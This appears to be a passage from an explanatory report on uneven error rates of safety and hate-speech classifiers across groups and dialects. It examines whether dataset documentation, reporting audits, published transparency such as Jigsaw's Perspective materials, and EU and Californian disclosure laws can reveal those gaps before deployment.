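Suppose that 10% of posts mentioning group A and 20% of posts mentioning group B are abusive. For both groups, 80% of the classifier's flags are correct (its precision) and it misses 20% of the abusive posts. It then wrongly flags 2.2% of harmless posts mentioning A and 5% of those mentioning B. To lower B's rate to 2.2% at the same precision, the classifier would have to miss 64% of the abusive posts mentioning B. The group that attracts more abuse therefore has either a larger share of its harmless posts flagged or more of the abuse missed, unless the platform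 accepts different precision for the two groups or finds a better classifier.

Meta faced a similar choice in January 2025, when it changed its policies to allow more speech. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the company halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, while the amount of violating content stayed largely unchanged in most categories. But violent and graphic content on Facebook rose to 0.09%, from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Meta attributed the increase partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. The people who saw the additional violent content may not have been the same people whose posts stayed up.

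## Does data documentation reveal the problem before deployment?

Documentation of training data can contain clues to an error gap, but in the best-known cases people found the gap by testing the classifier or examining its decisions. Dataset creators often leave out who wrote and labelled the texts. Even otherwise complete documentation can omit the share of each group's texts that annotators labelled harmful, which would have been the most useful warning about the Wikipedia and Twitter data.

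### What goes into each document

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposes the data statement, a written description of a language dataset. It has fields for why the creators chose the texts, which variety of the language the texts are in, who wrote them and who annotated them. For both writers and annotators, the creators should report age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status. The annotator field also covers relevant training and includes the people who wrote the annotation guidelines. *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (McMillan-Major and Bender, 2024) keeps both demographic fields and adds sections on limitations and maintenance.

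These fields correspond to several known causes of error gaps. The reason for choosing the texts should reveal whether they were found by keyword search, and the language field might show that nobody knows how much AAE the data contains. The annotator field covers annotators' backgrounds, which can affect labels, as *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found across four tasks with 45,000 annotations from nearly 1,500 people. But the 2018 template has no entry for annotators' beliefs, which mattered more than race in Sap and colleagues' 2021 study.

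Datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and others proposed in 2018, can describe any kind of data, including images. The version that Boyd (2020) tested for *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* covers why the dataset exists, what it contains, how its creators collected and labelled it, and what it is suitable for. Its questions include whether the dataset identifies subpopulations and whether anyone has analysed how using the dataset might affect the people in it.

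Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and others proposed in 2019, describe the trained model instead of the data. They are meant to include test results for each relevant group, so a properly completed card would report an error gap directly. The developer still has to choose the groups and run the tests.

Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets, and its responsible-AI fields include one for annotator demographics. *CroissantMiner* (2026), a study of software that fills in these fields automatically, lists "Graduate and undergraduate students" as the correct entry for a Russian version of a well-known exam benchmark. That entry is valid, but a similar one for a hate speech dataset would not show whether any of the students knew the dialect they were labelling.

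### How often researchers report these details

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published at major language-technology venues between 2018 and 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, extracted the details of each task. On a test set, it agreed with the answers human readers had settled on about as well as two human readers agreed with each other. The table shows the share of tasks for which a paper reported each detail.

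| Detail | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Annotators' age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Annotators' country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Annotators' political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Annotators' proficiency in the language | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Training for the task | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Full guidelines available | 20.1% | 39.8% |

Reporting has improved, but from a very low base. The audit has no category for annotators' race or dialect, so a paper could report everything the audit counts without showing whether any annotator understood AAE. The true reporting rates may also be lower, because the researchers found papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "manual annotation", which favours papers that emphasise their annotation.

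To follow the trend, Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave each task a score:

reporting score = applicable details reported / applicable details

In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs most of these venues, introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data and annotators. Scores rose only slightly that year and then improved more slowly than before. This doesn't show that the checklist failed, because authors may already have been adopting the practices it lists, and an earlier checklist at another conference may have influenced them.

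Papers on hate speech, bias and similar subjects did not score systematically higher on documentation, although annotators' backgrounds matter most for these subjects. Papers that used people to evaluate a model reported less than papers that created a dataset. This makes error gaps harder to measure, because a false positive rate depends on who labelled the test examples.

In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) reviewed 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages. They found no annotator demographics for 78 of them. Age and gender were each available for 33, sexual orientation for six and political leanings for three. They also found that 73 relied at least partly on keyword searches, 23 gave no definition of hate speech, and 69 had no clear account of quality checks. Vidgen and Derczynski found similarly little information about annotators in 2020, but the two reviews counted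 different things and cover many of the same datasets, so comparing them can't show whether reporting has improved.

Test results by group are also often missing. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy's review of 56 hate-detection studies. Only 20 of the studies (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, while 25 gave information about computing costs. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report a fairness evaluation.

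*AdaQE-CG* (2026) measured the completeness of online model and data cards and found that popular models and datasets had more complete ones. Datasets with crowdsourced labels tended to have less complete cards, with a correlation of −0.384. The study suggests that this is because crowdsourcing is harder to coordinate and lacks central oversight. If so, documentation is least complete for the datasets whose users most need to know who did the labelling.

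Counting filled fields can mislead in both directions. In the Russian example, one of the automated systems that *CroissantMiner* tested left the annotator field empty, even though its explanation mentioned the students. Anyone who searched only the Croissant file would have missed this information. A filled field can also contain almost no information. *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021) describes a collection of aggressive social media posts in several South Asian languages and English. In its data statement's section on who wrote the posts, the dataset's creators say they can establish only the writers' language. They assume that many were Indian or Bangladeshi but say they have no data to support this.

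Bender and Friedman reasonably argue that an explicit "not available" is still useful. A developer who reads it learns that nobody has checked whether the data includes the people who will use the system. An empty field could also mean that nobody took the time to fill it in.

### Which facts would have predicted the gaps?

Documentation is useful before deployment only if someone has already recorded the relevant fact. The table shows whether this happened in four cases. "Beforehand" means before release for the datasets and the guard model, and before May 2021 for Meta.

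| Case | Fact that would have predicted the gap | Was it on record beforehand? | Who found the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments and the word "gay" | More than half of the training comments containing the word were toxic | Anyone with the labelled comments could have counted them, but the figures appeared only in the study of the bias | Users who typed in test sentences, and Jigsaw's own researchers |
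| Twitter data that Davidson and others released in 2017, and AAE | Annotators called only 2.8% of the AAE tweets neutral | Partly: the source of the search terms was public, but the dialect figures came later | Outside researchers and one of the dataset's creators, in 2019 |
| Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew | Meta had a hostile-speech classifier for Arabic but not for Hebrew | Meta presumably knew, but BSR's report gives no sign of an earlier public record | BSR, using Meta's internal data, in 2022 |
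| WildGuard and reclaimed slurs | Not established; possibly how its training examples treated such slurs | Partly: GPT-4's role in labelling was public, but that alone doesn't predict this error | Chance and Chang, who are outside researchers, in 2026 |

In the Wikipedia and Twitter cases, the missing fact was a simple ratio:

harmful share for group g = texts from or about g labelled harmful / all texts from or about g

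No field in the 2018 data statement asks for the share of each dialect's text that was labeled offensive. Suppose two teams each collect 10,000 tweets, 1,000 of them in African American English (AAE), and hire the same annotators. The annotators label 300 of the AAE tweets offensive in one dataset and 970 in the other. The demographic fields of the two data statements could be identical, although a classifier trained on the second dataset is much more likely to treat the dialect itself as offensive. A dataset's creator could report the share under "other", but would first have to think of calculating it. The creator would also need a way to identify which tweets are in AAE, which would introduce errors.

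The Wikipedia case also shows that a recorded fact can draw attention to the wrong cause. In a blog post, Rob (2017) discussed a criticism that 65% of the annotators were men and that non-native English speakers were over-represented. Rob pointed out that anyone could use the data to test whether this mattered by comparing labels across gender, age, education and first language, which is a good argument for publishing such details. But the trouble with "gay" apparently came from which comments the team had collected, not from the labels, so better information about the annotators probably wouldn't have revealed it.

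Even perfect documentation of the Arabic training data would not have shown that Meta had no Hebrew classifier. That gap would have appeared only in a list of the languages and harms that Meta's classifiers covered.

### A data statement written before the gap was known

The closest thing to a test of whether documentation can predict bias involves two sets of tweets. Waseem and Hovy collected the first partly through searches for a cooking show, and activists later labeled tweets from the same searches for the second. Bender and Friedman wrote a data statement for both sets in 2018, based on conversations with Zeerak Waseem. The main studies of the sets' topic bias, and of how classifiers trained on them treat African American English, came out in 2019.

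The statement contains several useful warnings. It lists all 17 search terms and says that about 23% of the tweets were responses to the cooking show and that Islam was the dominant topic of the racist tweets. A careful reader could have predicted that a classifier would learn these topics. The statement also says that most of the writers were probably white and that nobody knew which varieties of English the data included, which should have made a developer hesitate to use the classifier on AAE without testing it.

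According to the data statement's section on annotators, the 16 activists were recruited for their understanding of feminism, but none gave their ethnicity as Black, and only one was a native speaker of English, alongside Danish. Davidson and colleagues later suggested that shared bias might explain why the activists' labels had not removed the AAE gap. Given their backgrounds, the activists may instead not have known the dialect, although the keyword searches could also have caused the gap. Only the country of residence was known for the 1,065 crowdworkers who labelled the same material.

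One entry in the statement is accurate but could have misled a reader. It gives the source of the data as more than 1,500 Twitter accounts, which sounds varied, but leaves out that one account wrote nearly all the racist tweets. A better entry would give, for each label, the share of tweets written by the account that contributed the most.

No one seems to have used this statement to predict the AAE gap before measuring it, so its warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight. A developer in 2018 would have had to decide which of its many details to test.

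### How much did Perspective's documentation explain?

Jigsaw's openness about Perspective was not enough to make the service easy to understand. Jigsaw published model cards, advice on thresholds and part of the model's design, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as uncommon for a commercial service. It also published evidence of the service's bias against identity terms and later ran a public competition on the problem. But it did not document Perspective's data sources, annotator demographics or labelling procedures. The annotator details in the blog post concern the public Wikipedia comments, which were only part of the deployed service's training data.

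Outsiders could therefore measure gaps but not explain them. For example, Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. The training data may have contained too few abusive Hindi comments, or annotators may have treated the word as mild. A count of Hindi examples by label and a record of the annotators' language skills would have helped separate these explanations. With that information, Jigsaw's users would also have known what to fix or avoid.

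Jigsaw left out some details that affect how auditors should run their tests. The published documentation did not say that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. If one group's posts tend to be longer and any abuse in them comes near the end, Perspective would miss more of it, and an auditor might wrongly blame the group's vocabulary. Updates like the one that changed the RealToxicityPrompts scores could also soon make accurate results out of date.

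Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's failures are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much, and that no comparable evidence exists for its closed competitors. The amount of criticism each service has received is therefore a poor basis for comparison, because it would lead buyers to favour companies that publish nothing.

OpenAI's moderation service offers its model under a single name that always refers to the latest version, so users can't tell from the name when the model has changed. Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, warns in its documentation that it scores swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author" and may be biased against vulnerable minorities. The warning is accurate and developers would see it before deployment, but it doesn't stop the classifier from making these errors.

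Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model for each language, the annotation guidelines and the remaining score distributions before the service closes. The guidelines would help explain past errors, but they would not show who applied them. Jigsaw's closing notice does not mention releasing any of these materials.

### Do developers notice more when they have a datasheet?

Supporters of documentation argue that it shows developers what to test and helps them trace errors afterwards. Bender and Friedman illustrate this with an imaginary American hospital that builds a system to detect disease outbreaks from tweets and shares it with a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria. The system performs badly there because one component, trained on edited British and American text, discards local English as "not English". With a data statement for each component, the Nigerian hospital's staff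 could have spotted the mismatch and asked for a replacement. The failure is realistic, and the language filter used for C4 may have removed pages in African American English in the same way.

The main objection is that a completed form can show that a dataset lacks AAE, but not how many harmless AAE posts the classifier will flag. Bender and Friedman themselves say that data statements don't solve the whole problem and that nobody can test the statements' benefits in advance. They also imagine a conference making the statements compulsory. In that scenario, some researchers reuse old datasets because they can copy the existing statements, and reviewers reject papers from under-represented regions for incomplete forms.

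In July 2020, Boyd tested what developers notice by asking 23 machine-learning engineers and students to think aloud while considering a task for a jewellery chain. The chain wanted to detect faces on its security cameras and later recognise thieves. Everyone received 171 photographs, which Boyd had chosen so that about 89% appeared to show white people and 71% men. Eleven randomly selected participants also received a datasheet.

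| First mention of any ethical problem | With a datasheet (11) | Without a datasheet (12) |
|---|---|---|
| While working on the task | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before a question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| After a direct question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The result favours datasheets, but the groups were small. If datasheets made no difference, random assignment would still produce a gap at least as large as the one in the first row about 22% of the time. The difference was also smaller for the problem most closely related to an error gap. Five participants with a datasheet and four without one raised the problem of biased training data while working, although the datasheet stated that the data reflected a mostly white and male source. When Boyd asked directly, every participant without a datasheet named an ethical problem of some kind. A colleague who asks "Who might this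 fail for?" may therefore help people notice some of the same problems as a datasheet would.

In the recordings, one participant dismissed much of the datasheet as irrelevant, then became uneasy on reading that nobody had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it. Another took the datasheet's existence as a sign that someone had probably already discussed the concerns, but kept reading critically. A less careful reader might have relied on that assumption, so documentation could also create false confidence.

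Participants in Boyd's experiment worked with face images and made a plan but didn't build a classifier, so the experiment can't show whether noticing a problem leads to fewer errors. No published study seems to have compared the error gaps between groups in deployed safety classifiers developed with and without data documentation. The argument for documentation therefore rests on plausible reasoning, a few cases examined afterwards and one small experiment on what people notice.

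### What the law requires

Hartmann and colleagues observe that recent European and British laws impose duties based on the assumption that harmful content can be measured. But the main European and Californian disclosure rules don't require platforms to publish their moderation errors broken down by dialect or by the group a post mentions.

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services, apart from small ones, to report at least once a year on their moderation, including the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. Article 42 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break these figures down by official EU language. This could reveal that a classifier works worse in Maltese than in German. But Arabic and Hebrew are not official EU languages, so the rule doesn't require separate figures for them. Article 15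 also doesn't require separate rates for wrongful flags and missed harm, so a tool could have the same overall error rate in two languages while mostly flagging harmless posts in one and mostly missing harmful posts in the other.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act addresses the causes more directly. It requires developers of high-risk systems to consider where their data came from, how it was labelled and whether it contains biases that could lead to discrimination. The Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, education and policing, but does not list ordinary moderation of posts, so Article 10 does not cover most moderation classifiers. It could cover a classifier sold for a listed use, such as screening job applicants.

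The AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. This requirement may cover the language model that a developer builds a guard from. But the summary describes content, so it does not have to identify the people who labelled the guard's safety examples.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' sources and, for labelled data, the types of labels. A developer can comply by stating that the labels were "safe" and "unsafe" without saying who assigned them. A classifier that returns only a score probably doesn't count as generative AI under this law. It is less clear whether the law covers a guard model that writes out its verdict.
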